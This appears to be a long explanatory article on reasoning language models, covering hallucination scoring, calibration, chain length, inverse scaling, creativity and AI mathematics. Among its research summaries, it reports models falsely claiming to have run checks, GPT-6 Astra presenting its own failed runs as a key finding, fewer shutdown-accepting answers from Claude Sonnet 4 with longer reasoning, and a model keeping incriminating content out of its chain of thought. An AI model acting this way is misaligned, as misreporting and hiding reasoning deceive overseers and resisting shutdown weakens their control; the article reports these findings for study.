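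If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, a model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. If it is only 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should say "I don't know".

With *t* = 0.5, the penalty is 1 point. With *t* = 0 there is no penalty, which is how most benchmarks work now.

Changing the penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's post compares two small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost every question, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined more than half. The last three columns of the table below show the points each model would earn per hundred questions, and the bottom two rows show the same calculation for PersonQA.

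| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 47 | 31 | −1 |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 59 | 26 | −40 |

(OpenAI's figures for o4-mini on SimpleQA differ slightly between the system card and the post.)

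On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini and o3 beats o1. Both results reverse if each wrong answer loses even one point. With that penalty, a model that answered "I don't know" to every SimpleQA question would beat both of the small models. None of these models were told about a penalty, and they might have guessed less if they had been. But all four are reasoning models, and they decline to answer at very different rates, so a developer can evidently build a reasoning model that guesses much less than o4-mini.

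Kalai and colleagues don't think more hallucination tests will solve the problem, because a cautious model will look worse on most of the results people compare as long as the best-known benchmarks reward guessing. They want those benchmarks scored differently. Their argument concerns incentives, and OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The training experiments of Shi and colleagues are stronger evidence of a cause. Models trained on answerable problems, where declining was never rewarded, declined less often, and most declined far more often once the training included problems that rewarded declining.

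### Saying how sure it is

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if a model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%.

Reasoning seems to help models express their confidence more accurately. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked six reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts to answer questions from six datasets and rate their confidence on a ten-level scale, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better on every measure of calibration.

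Higher accuracy does not fully explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 answered 57% correctly and its non-reasoning counterpart 64%. Yet the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 21 points for GLM-Z1 and 25 for the other model. On TriviaQA, where the two were about equally accurate, the gaps were 3 and 8 points. Non-reasoning models tended to state high confidence in all their answers. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of its answers.

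Yoon and colleagues stopped one model's chain at many points to see how its confidence changed on a question whose answer was Cleisthenes. The model would have answered correctly at every point. Its confidence rose when the chain mentioned that Cleisthenes had also created the council of 500, fell when the chain turned to Pericles, a later figure, as an alternative, and recovered when the chain ruled him out. Over many questions, the reasoning models became better calibrated as their chains went on, while the non-reasoning models didn't. Calibration got much worse when the researchers removed detours like the one about Pericles, and telling a model to think about its own confidence helped only a little. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when given examples of chains that explored alternatives.

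Yao and colleagues, however, found that models with only fine-tuning or only reinforcement learning were worse calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts. But they measured confidence differently, by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer appeared. A model could give the same wrong name all ten times, which this method counts as full confidence, and still state a confidence of only 60% when asked.

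Reasoning models are better at stating their confidence but worse at abstaining. They state their confidence when a prompt asks for it, whereas abstaining depends on what they do without being asked. A developer could ask for a confidence level and withhold any answer rated below a chosen threshold. This would work imperfectly, since one of the better-calibrated models, a version of Qwen distilled from R1, rarely rated its confidence below 55%, however hard the question was.

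### Errors that are harder to detect

Some software tries to detect hallucinations without asking the model, for example by checking the probability the model assigned to its answer. A low probability often means the answer is wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts weaken this signal.

A model's answer probabilities can be scored by how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Probabilities unrelated to correctness would score 50%. On a set of school science questions, a step-by-step prompt raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 90.5% to 97.7% but lowered this score from 86.0% to 77.4%. On the broad exam MMLU, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 91.6% and the score fell from 80.0% to 76.1%.

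This is probably because the written reasoning makes the answer that follows more probable, whether or not the reasoning is sound. In one example, a model's answer was that the Earth is closest to the Sun during the summer, though it is actually closest in early January. A detector gave this answer a high hallucination score when there were no written steps, but only an average score when it followed steps about the Earth's orbit.

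Detectors that compare several answers to the same question held up better than those that use the network's internal signals or the model's assessment of itself. The weaker result for self-assessment seems at odds with what Yoon and colleagues found, although the two groups used different models and prompted them differently.

The steps still help, even though the weaker signal gives users less warning of each error. On the science questions, wrong answers fell from 9.5 per hundred to 2.3, and the few that remained may have been hard to detect in any case.

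### Current models

In September 2025, OpenAI said that its new GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on real ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was much less likely to repeat the reported error.

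The improvement was greatest when the models had very little time to reason. Longer chains can't explain this gain, so Astra must have become more accurate in some other way, probably through its training. At higher settings, reasoning may also have been catching many of Sol's errors already, leaving less room for improvement. The test somewhat favors a new model, because OpenAI chose conversations in which earlier models had made mistakes. OpenAI points out that this selection also makes the error rates much higher than in ordinary use.

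Astra also reported its work more honestly than Sol in two OpenAI tests. In the first, OpenAI gave both models tasks that would normally require a search, but the search tool was broken. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's final message failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as Astra's. In the second, a set of coding tasks, Sol made false reports, such as claiming to have run a check that it had not run, about four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, and it ran both tests without the standard instructions against dishonesty that it uses in its products.

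Both models used their maximum reasoning effort in these two tests, so the large difference between them can't be due to only one of them reasoning. The small open models of 2025 invented more tools when they reasoned, but Astra's results suggest that developers can greatly reduce false claims about tools without giving up long reasoning. The results don't show whether Astra would make even fewer false claims at lower effort. The same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, so people reading the chain may be less likely to catch the remaining false claims.

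## 2024–2026: When longer reasoning stops helping

Models trained with reinforcement learning learned to write chains of thought thousands of tokens long, and their maths scores rose as the chains grew. Extra steps give a model more computation and more chances to check its work, but each step can also introduce an error. Beyond some length, which depends on the question and the model, a longer chain uses more computation without improving accuracy, and on some tasks it makes the answers worse.

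### How small errors add up

Suppose a solution takes 50 steps, a model gets each one right 98% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the answer. The chance that all 50 steps succeed is

> 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If the model checks each step and repairs four out of five mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of getting all 50 steps right rises to 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 0.82. But if checking also makes 1% of the correct steps wrong, that chance falls to about 50%. At 2%, it falls to about 30%, which is lower than without any checking.

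The size of the steps matters too, because a few large steps leave fewer places to slip but each is harder. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, put this trade-off into a formula. A model of capability *M* splits a problem of difficulty *T* into *N* equal steps. It sets up each step wrongly with probability σ, and gets the step's answer wrong with probability *T*/(*NM*). Leaving out a constant factor,

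> accuracy = [(1 − σ) × (1 − *T*/(*NM*))]^*N*

With σ = 1% and a problem where *T* = *M*, accuracy is about 25% with 2 steps, peaks at 32% with 8, and falls to 22% with 50. For a model twice as capable, accuracy peaks at 56% with 4 steps. In general, the best number of steps rises with the difficulty of the problem and falls with the capability of the model. The formula has no separate term for correcting mistakes, so it fits a plain series of steps better than one with many checks.

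Wu and colleagues looked for the same peak in real models. They had Qwen2.5 chat models of several sizes write 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard competition problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did best with 14 steps and the 72-billion-parameter model with 4. The larger model scored up to 40 points lower with its longest solutions than at its best length. Thirty problems is a small sample, and picking the best length after seeing the scores makes that length look better than it is.

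Their experiments with small networks trained only on addition give cleaner evidence. On problems with 24 additions, a network was right 96% of the time when it worked in 5 steps and 68% when it did one addition per step. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers then moved the network towards 5 steps. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer chains as similar training went on, which would make sense if it started well below its best length. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about capability from a different theory, and adds that AIME problems vary too much in difficulty to share one best length.

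### Why wrong answers tend to be longer

Hard questions make a model write more and fail more often, so the fact that wrong answers often come from longer chains doesn't by itself show that length does harm. Suppose a model solves an easy question 90% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 95% with 2,000, and a hard one 30% of the time with 10,000 tokens and 50% with 20,000. Longer reasoning helps on both. But if the model spends 1,000 tokens on the easy question and 20,000 on the hard one, its short chains will be right 90% of the time and its long ones only 50%.

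*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) removes this effect by collecting 16 chains for each question and comparing each chain only with others for the same question. In a similar comparison in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), choosing the shortest chain for each question raised average accuracy on maths tests by 2.2 to 15.7 points over a random choice, while choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all the tests.

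Even this doesn't prove that the length caused the errors. An early mistake may have caused the length, if the model kept writing because its later steps didn't fit together. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports that two reasoning models changed approach more often in their wrong answers, and often dropped promising ideas too soon. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites that work as finding 225% more tokens and 418% more changes of approach for wrong answers. Stopping a chain early after such a mistake would save money but probably wouldn't correct the answer.

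A better test is to vary the length directly. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained several versions of three small models with different penalties for length. On many of the tests, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. The best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version with no penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000.

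However, Nohara and colleagues found that each model's most common answer to a question was right more often as the chains grew, even where the average attempt was getting worse because single attempts strayed more from that answer. Longer reasoning may therefore still help someone who takes a vote over many attempts, even when it hurts someone who asks once.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found a similar scatter in larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. They divided errors into two parts. A model that always picks the same wrong option has a bias, whereas one that picks different options each time has variance. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

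> error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

This share rose with the length of the reasoning. It was also higher for the longer half of a model's attempts at the same question, although both halves were about equally accurate. But when the researchers asked for more reasoning, accuracy improved, and the inconsistency fell slightly in every model but Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that larger reasoning budgets allow more error correction. Averaging *E* attempts also helped, reducing the variance to about 1/*E* of its original size without changing the bias.

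Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that their measure of incoherence is only a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, though it hardly ever errs, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion. Both are fair objections to the forecast about AI risk. They are weaker against the narrower finding that long chains go with inconsistent answers, which Nohara and colleagues also saw.

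### Tasks on which more thought does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They tested nine models: three versions of Claude, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, DeepSeek-R1, and two Qwen models. They asked for different amounts of reasoning in one set-up, and in the other they had each model answer a question five times and ranked its attempts by length.

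The simplest task is to count a few fruits, say an apple and an orange, when the question also contains irrelevant probabilities or computer code. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distraction was mathematical and to about 80% when it was code. With five mathematical distractions, R1 was right in 70% of its shortest attempts and 30% of its longest. In their chains of thought, models consider the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant numbers, as if they had to use everything in the question.

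OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted these distractions but had trouble with questions worded like well-known puzzles. One question begins like the birthday paradox, a puzzle about how likely two people in a room are to share a birthday, but asks only how many rooms there are. o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours were by far the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Adding examples of students with known grades to the prompt largely fixed this.

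In logic-grid puzzles, which ask who lives where or owns what, longer attempts at the same puzzle were generally less accurate and contained more second-guessing. But when the researchers asked for more reasoning, several models showed no clear trend and some improved. Here too, the longer attempts may have been long largely because the models got stuck.

Gema and colleagues also asked models how they felt about being shut down. With more reasoning, the share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and hardly changed for R1. Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preference was real. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

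Accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests stayed high however long the models reasoned. The new tasks therefore show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not how often this happens in normal use. The counting task provides the strongest evidence, because Claude's accuracy fell when the researchers themselves increased the amount of reasoning.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple argued for a more serious limit in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models on four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks and 1,023 for 10. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may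 be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the moves against the rules.

On the easiest versions of the puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models did as well or better without reasoning. Reasoning helped on harder versions, but beyond a certain puzzle size every model scored close to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle, so that they only had to follow it, made no real difference.

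*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the largest puzzles needed answers too long for the models to write, that some of the River Crossing cases had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. One of its authors credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated two of the puzzles and confirmed that some of the original cases were impossible.

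Shojaee and colleagues responded by revising their paper. They dropped Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs, but stood by their main findings. With 8 disks, which take 255 moves, models typically made their first mistake around move 40, long before they could reach the output limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports them on this point. In its Tower of Hanoi tests, no answer reached the 30,000-token limit, so the limit can't have been the main problem.

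Still, accuracy on Tower of Hanoi could collapse without reasoning breaking down at some threshold. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would solve 5 disks in 73% of attempts, 7 disks in 28%, 8 disks in 8%, and 10 disks almost never. Shojaee and colleagues found that R1 also collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. That rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but a model can make mistakes without any randomness.

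A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results either, because Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The River Crossing result is the hardest to explain by length, because the models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of that puzzle in training. If so, the failure reflects what the models had learned more than how long they could reason.

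Both re-tests date from 2025, so they don't show how the models of late 2026 would do on these puzzles. A model that can run code doesn't need to write out the moves, since a short program solves Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out such tools because they wanted to test the reasoning itself. The puzzle results are therefore good evidence that the models of early 2025 made mistakes when they carried out long procedures without running code, but they do little to show a general limit on what reasoning models can solve.

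### What the extra tokens buy

Reasoning models also write long responses to questions that need little reasoning. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* that these models used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary ones to add 2 and 3. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, reached the answer after 39 tokens but wrote 901, solving the sum 13 times and checking it in binary and Roman numerals. Across three maths tests, the first solution was already right in more than 92% of the responses that contained the right answer.

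The last column of this table divides the extra tokens that R1 used by the extra questions it got right.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B, no long reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Extra tokens per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (primary school maths) | 95.6%, 166 tokens | 97.1%, 845 tokens | 45,000 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 92.6%, 220 tokens | 96.4%, 1,056 tokens | 22,000 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 75.4%, 553 tokens | 96.4%, 2,704 tokens | 10,000 |

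R1 wrote about five times as much as Llama on every test, but scored 21 points higher on the hardest test and only 1.5 points higher on the easiest. The two models differ in more than their reasoning, so the last column is a rough guide to the effect of reasoning.

Companies charge for the whole hidden chain, so longer chains cost more. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, each extra right answer would cost about 45 cents on the primary school problems and 10 cents on the competition problems. Longer chains also take more time, because a model writes its tokens one after another. At 50 tokens a second, R1's average answer to a competition problem would take 54 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for an answer as long as Llama's. A chain of 20,000 tokens would cost 20 cents and take nearly seven minutes.

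Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured the waste by cutting off correct chains after each step and making the model answer. On two maths tests, four reasoning models could have stopped, on average, after the first 7% to 39% of their steps and still answered correctly. Even on the hardest problems, between 46% and 85% of the steps were unnecessary. When GPT-4o mini had to answer from these models' partial chains, it could do without only 31% to 60% of the steps. Some of this waste can be identified only afterwards, because a model's answer partway through a problem could be wrong, and further checking might catch the error.

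Turning reasoning off everywhere would be a poor solution, so the savings have to come from reasoning less on easy questions. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), models that didn't use extended thinking scored between 81% and 97% on easy questions but between 3.5% and 32% on hard ones.

### Deciding when to stop

A reasoning model stops reasoning when it writes an end marker, and its training determines how likely it is to write that marker at each point. A user's effort setting shifts this behaviour, but companies don't publish how their settings work. In tests by Gema and colleagues, asking for a larger reasoning budget made chains longer, but only loosely in proportion. The newest Claude and GPT models choose how much to write within the user's effort setting.

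Ordinary training with checkable rewards does little to discourage long reasoning, because a right answer earns the same reward after 100 tokens as after 10,000. Zhai and colleagues prove that no finite average length is optimal under such a reward. That can hold only if further reasoning never lowers the chance of a right answer, and experiments by Wu and colleagues show that it sometimes does. Rewarding correct answers already favours shorter chains when extra steps cause errors, but the developer has to penalise length to discourage steps that are merely useless.

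One method that Nohara and colleagues tested, called ALP, makes that price depend on how easy the question is:

> reward = 1 if correct, otherwise 0, minus β × length × the share of attempts that were right

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and the share of right attempts has a minimum of one attempt in the group. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and β is 0.00005 per token. A 4,000-token answer loses 0.2 points if all eight attempts were right, but only 0.025 if one was. The penalty also lets the model learn from easy questions, where eight right attempts would otherwise all earn the same reward and teach it nothing. Shorter attempts now earn more than longer ones, so the model learns to be brief.

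Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview on trimmed versions of its own solutions, which shortened its output on MATH500 by 48.6% without lowering its accuracy. However, shorter chains leave less reasoning to monitor.

Distinguishing hard questions from those a model has almost no chance of solving is more difficult. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), a study of how to allocate reasoning, found that length mattered mainly on questions a model could solve some of the time. It made little difference on easy questions or on the hardest ones, which the model rarely solved at any length. ALP penalizes length least on questions the model always gets wrong, so it still allows the longest chains where they are least likely to help.

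## 2024–2026: What step-by-step reasoning does to creativity

Written steps help most when a question has a right answer that a model can work towards and check, while a request for a story or a new product idea has many acceptable answers. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* attributes the benefit of written steps to better choices among plausible next steps, and notes that this theory may not cover creative writing. In experiments so far, prompting a model to draft and revise a list of ideas has made the list more varied. Turning on a model's built-in reasoning has had less consistent effects on creative work.

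### Novel, useful, varied or well written

*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests marketing ideas, defines creativity in the standard way, as novelty plus appropriateness. Using a brick as a pillow, for example, would be novel but not useful. The Alternative Uses Test, from the 1950s, asks for creative uses of everyday objects such as bricks. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) scores models' answers to this test for originality, surprise and utility. Stories are harder to score because readers also care about tone, structure and coherence.

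Variety can only be judged across a set of answers. If a hundred café owners each ask a model for a name and all get the same clever one, a judge who sees one name at a time may rate it as more original than most human suggestions, even though the model gave only one idea. Similarly, training that removes a model's worst ideas can raise average usefulness while leaving fewer different ideas.

Researchers often measure variety by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. This method is sensitive to wording. For example, in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026), two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while a model's descriptions of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71.

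### Drafting and revising product ideas

Deng and colleagues instead sorted ideas by meaning. They asked people and GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each, one at a time, and treated each new GPT-4o session as a separate participant. A language model then labelled every idea with one of nine fitness areas, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms, giving 810 possible combinations.

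For the chain-of-thought version, GPT-4o wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and then wrote full descriptions. A group of 83 people also wrote ten short ideas and revised them to be as different as possible from the first versions.

| Source of 830 ideas (83 people or sessions) | Distinct combinations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one idea at a time | 85 |
| GPT-4o, drafting and revising | 152 |
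| GPT-4o, drafting and revising, with a persona | 240 |
| People, one idea at a time | 196 |
| People, drafting and revising | 184 |

Each new idea from GPT-4o added about 1.02 categories not yet used in that session, out of a possible 3. Drafting and revising raised this to 1.35. People stayed close to 1.02 whether or not they drafted and revised.

The researchers think an early idea, such as a device that tracks progress, stays in the text and makes later ideas more like it. Keeping earlier text in view helps with arithmetic but is a handicap here. Short titles leave the model less text to imitate.

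The personas, not the step-by-step prompt, made different sessions start in different places. When Deng and colleagues gave each of 99 sessions a randomly chosen character, such as an award-winning ink chemist, the number of combinations rose from 89 to 208, matching the number from 99 people. Personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs raised it only to 164.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the drafting prompt, unlike the ordinary one, also told the model to make its ideas bolder and more distinct. It also measured only variety, so a useless product counted as much as a good one. The ranking still held up when Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the ideas and a second model labeled them.

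*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) suggests that the instruction matters more than the extra steps. GPT-4o produced somewhat more varied product ideas when it drafted them and then revised them for diversity. But an agent that repeatedly revised ideas to make them bolder greatly reduced their variety. Asking for one idea in each of many separate sessions also reduced variety sharply, probably because the model had no access to ideas from the other sessions. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) had earlier found that step-by-step prompts were especially good at increasing variety, though ideas from groups of people were still slightly more varied.

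### Turning reasoning on and off

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) ran a cleaner test by giving Qwen3 the same requests and changing only whether it reasoned first. A second model, trained to judge similarity, compared stories in groups of three, and the researchers counted how often it matched a story with another from the same source. Qwen3's score for similarity to its own stories was 89.8 with reasoning and 83.5 without. By contrast, the thinking version of OLMo 3.1 was about 4 points less repetitive than the ordinary version, though the two were trained separately. The paper concludes that reasoning has at most a mild effect on the variety of stories, and that the effect depends on the model.

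Results also differ between models on *CREATE* (2026), a test of associative creativity that scores sets of answers on quality and diversity. A larger reasoning budget helped GPT-5-mini substantially but helped gpt-oss-120b little or not at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last, partly because it tended to avoid answers that might not be factual, a caution that prevents hallucinations but lowered its score here because the prompt asked for such answers.

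For writing, *R2-Write* (2026) reports only modest gains from long reasoning and offers a reason. When Qwen3 and DeepSeek models solved competition maths problems, they often checked an answer or abandoned a bad approach. When the same models planned a piece of writing, they mostly set subgoals and hardly ever checked or backtracked. The self-correction these models learned in maths training seems not to have carried over to prose. If so, a model trained to revise its drafts might gain more from reasoning.

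Language models did much of the judging in this research. One compared the stories, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the passages of reasoning for *R2-Write*. A model may favour the familiar style that its training rewarded, which would be a serious fault in a judge of originality. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, the models preferred their own output to better human work. Small differences in these scores shouldn't count for much until human readers compare stories written with and without reasoning, without knowing which is which.

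It can also be hard to stop a model from reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), 29 open-weight models were told to show no working but still answered at length a third of the time. For the most accurate of the 36 models studied, chain-of-thought prompting appeared to raise accuracy by 2.7 points, but the gain was 16.0 points when compared with answers the model was forced to give directly. These figures are for accuracy, but a creativity test could also understate the effect of reasoning if a model outlines a story unprompted before writing it.

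### How rewards can narrow the range of answers

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely, and in doing so can also favour one good answer over another that is just as good. Suppose a model can write a program in four ways. A, B and C work and earn a reward of 1, while D fails and earns 0.

| Answer | Reward | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
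| A | 1 | 30% | 85% |
| B | 1 | 15% | 11% |
| C | 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| D | 0 | 50% | 1.5% |

The model computes these probabilities from a score for each answer. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average change to an answer's score in one small step is proportional to

> probability × (reward − mean reward)

The mean reward starts at 0.5, so A's score rises by 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 units and C's by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. A's boost is six times as large because the model produces it six times as often. Repeating this step many times gives the last column of the table. The chance of a working program rises from 50% to about 98%, but C becomes half as likely. In 20 attempts, the chance of seeing C at least once falls from 64% to about 40%.

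A penalty for drifting away from the starting model, like the one in GRPO, can prevent this loss of variety. If training reaches the best possible balance between reward and penalty, each new probability is proportional to

> old probability × *e*^(reward ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. A, B and C have equal rewards, so they keep their original 6:3:1 ratio. The protection is weaker if the developer keeps updating the reference copy, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

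Preference training, which rewards the answers that people like best, can narrow the range of a model's answers even when the penalty works perfectly, because small differences in average ratings can produce large differences in how often the model gives each answer. If raters score answers A, B and C at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and β is 0.2, the formula turns a 60/30/10 split among them into about 83/15/2.

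There is some evidence of narrowing on checkable problems. In the pass@*k* dispute, Yue and colleagues found that training made a model's attempts more alike. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that, given enough attempts, reasoning models did as well or better when prompted to skip their long chains. But pass@*k* counts solved problems, so it measures variety only indirectly.

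Deng and colleagues measured variety by comparing the first idea from each session. The first ideas from ten people covered an average of 14.3 of the 28 categories, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for ten sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model. Every idea has three labels, so the minimum is 3, and GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas fell into almost the same categories each time. However, the two models differ in much more than reasoning, and the researchers suspect that newer training methods make a model favour a single response.

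A developer could counter this by splitting the reward equally among attempts that give the same answer. If five of eight attempts produce A, two produce B and one produces C, each A would earn 0.2, each B 0.5 and C the full 1. This works best with a reliable checker, because otherwise the model could earn rewards just by giving strange answers. *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025) instead rewards a model for associative thinking in its attempts, and reports improvements in both storytelling and code.

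### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Models from different companies can also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time, and reported that the answers formed just two groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and nearly the same prompt. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. They describe this as one dominant metaphor with many rarer ones. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it makes models look more alike than most topics would.

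Their other main objection is that the original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to look different. Even when two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, they passed the study's similarity threshold 20% to 32% of the time. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so this objection doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither study collected human answers to show how many people would also have written about a river.

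Deng and colleagues attribute this sameness to the first stage of training, which merges many people's knowledge into one distribution, and to preference training, which then favours what raters like on average. Both would affect a model even if it never wrote out a chain of thought.

In tests, choosing tokens more randomly did not close the gap in variety between models and people. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, which suggests that the less common ideas are still in the models.

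### Originality in mathematics and research

Creative problem-solving is easier to judge in mathematics, because experts and proof-checking programs can establish that a new result is correct. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the pseudonymous writer djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

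One sceptical explanation is that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which might need more searching than insight. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) noted in August that almost all the most famous problems AI had solved involved finding counterexamples. He also warned that this category is hard to define. For example, Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond some point is a sum of three primes. Formally, finding that point gives a counterexample to the claim that no such point exists, but nobody would describe the theorem that way.

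Later counts don't support the sceptical explanation. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share for the results OpenAI released in October, with 78 counterexamples out of 372.

The methods in these proofs are often familiar. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) describes the results that aren't counterexamples as new applications of known techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from another field. Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative". Using a known trick where no expert had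 thought to use it is novel and useful, so it meets the standard definition of creativity.

Models look less inventive in Epoch AI's research tasks. Hong reports that they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out key findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round, models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs in one experiment returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Trehan and Chopra (2026) saw similar weaknesses when they had AI agents attempt four research papers. Three attempts failed, and recurring problems included relying on defaults from the training data and poor taste in designing experiments.

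The two sets of findings are compatible. OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. A list of solved problems leaves out the rest, whereas Epoch AI graded the models it tested on every task. Mathematicians had also chosen the problems and stated them precisely, so OpenAI's model did not have to do the researcher's job of deciding which questions are worth asking.

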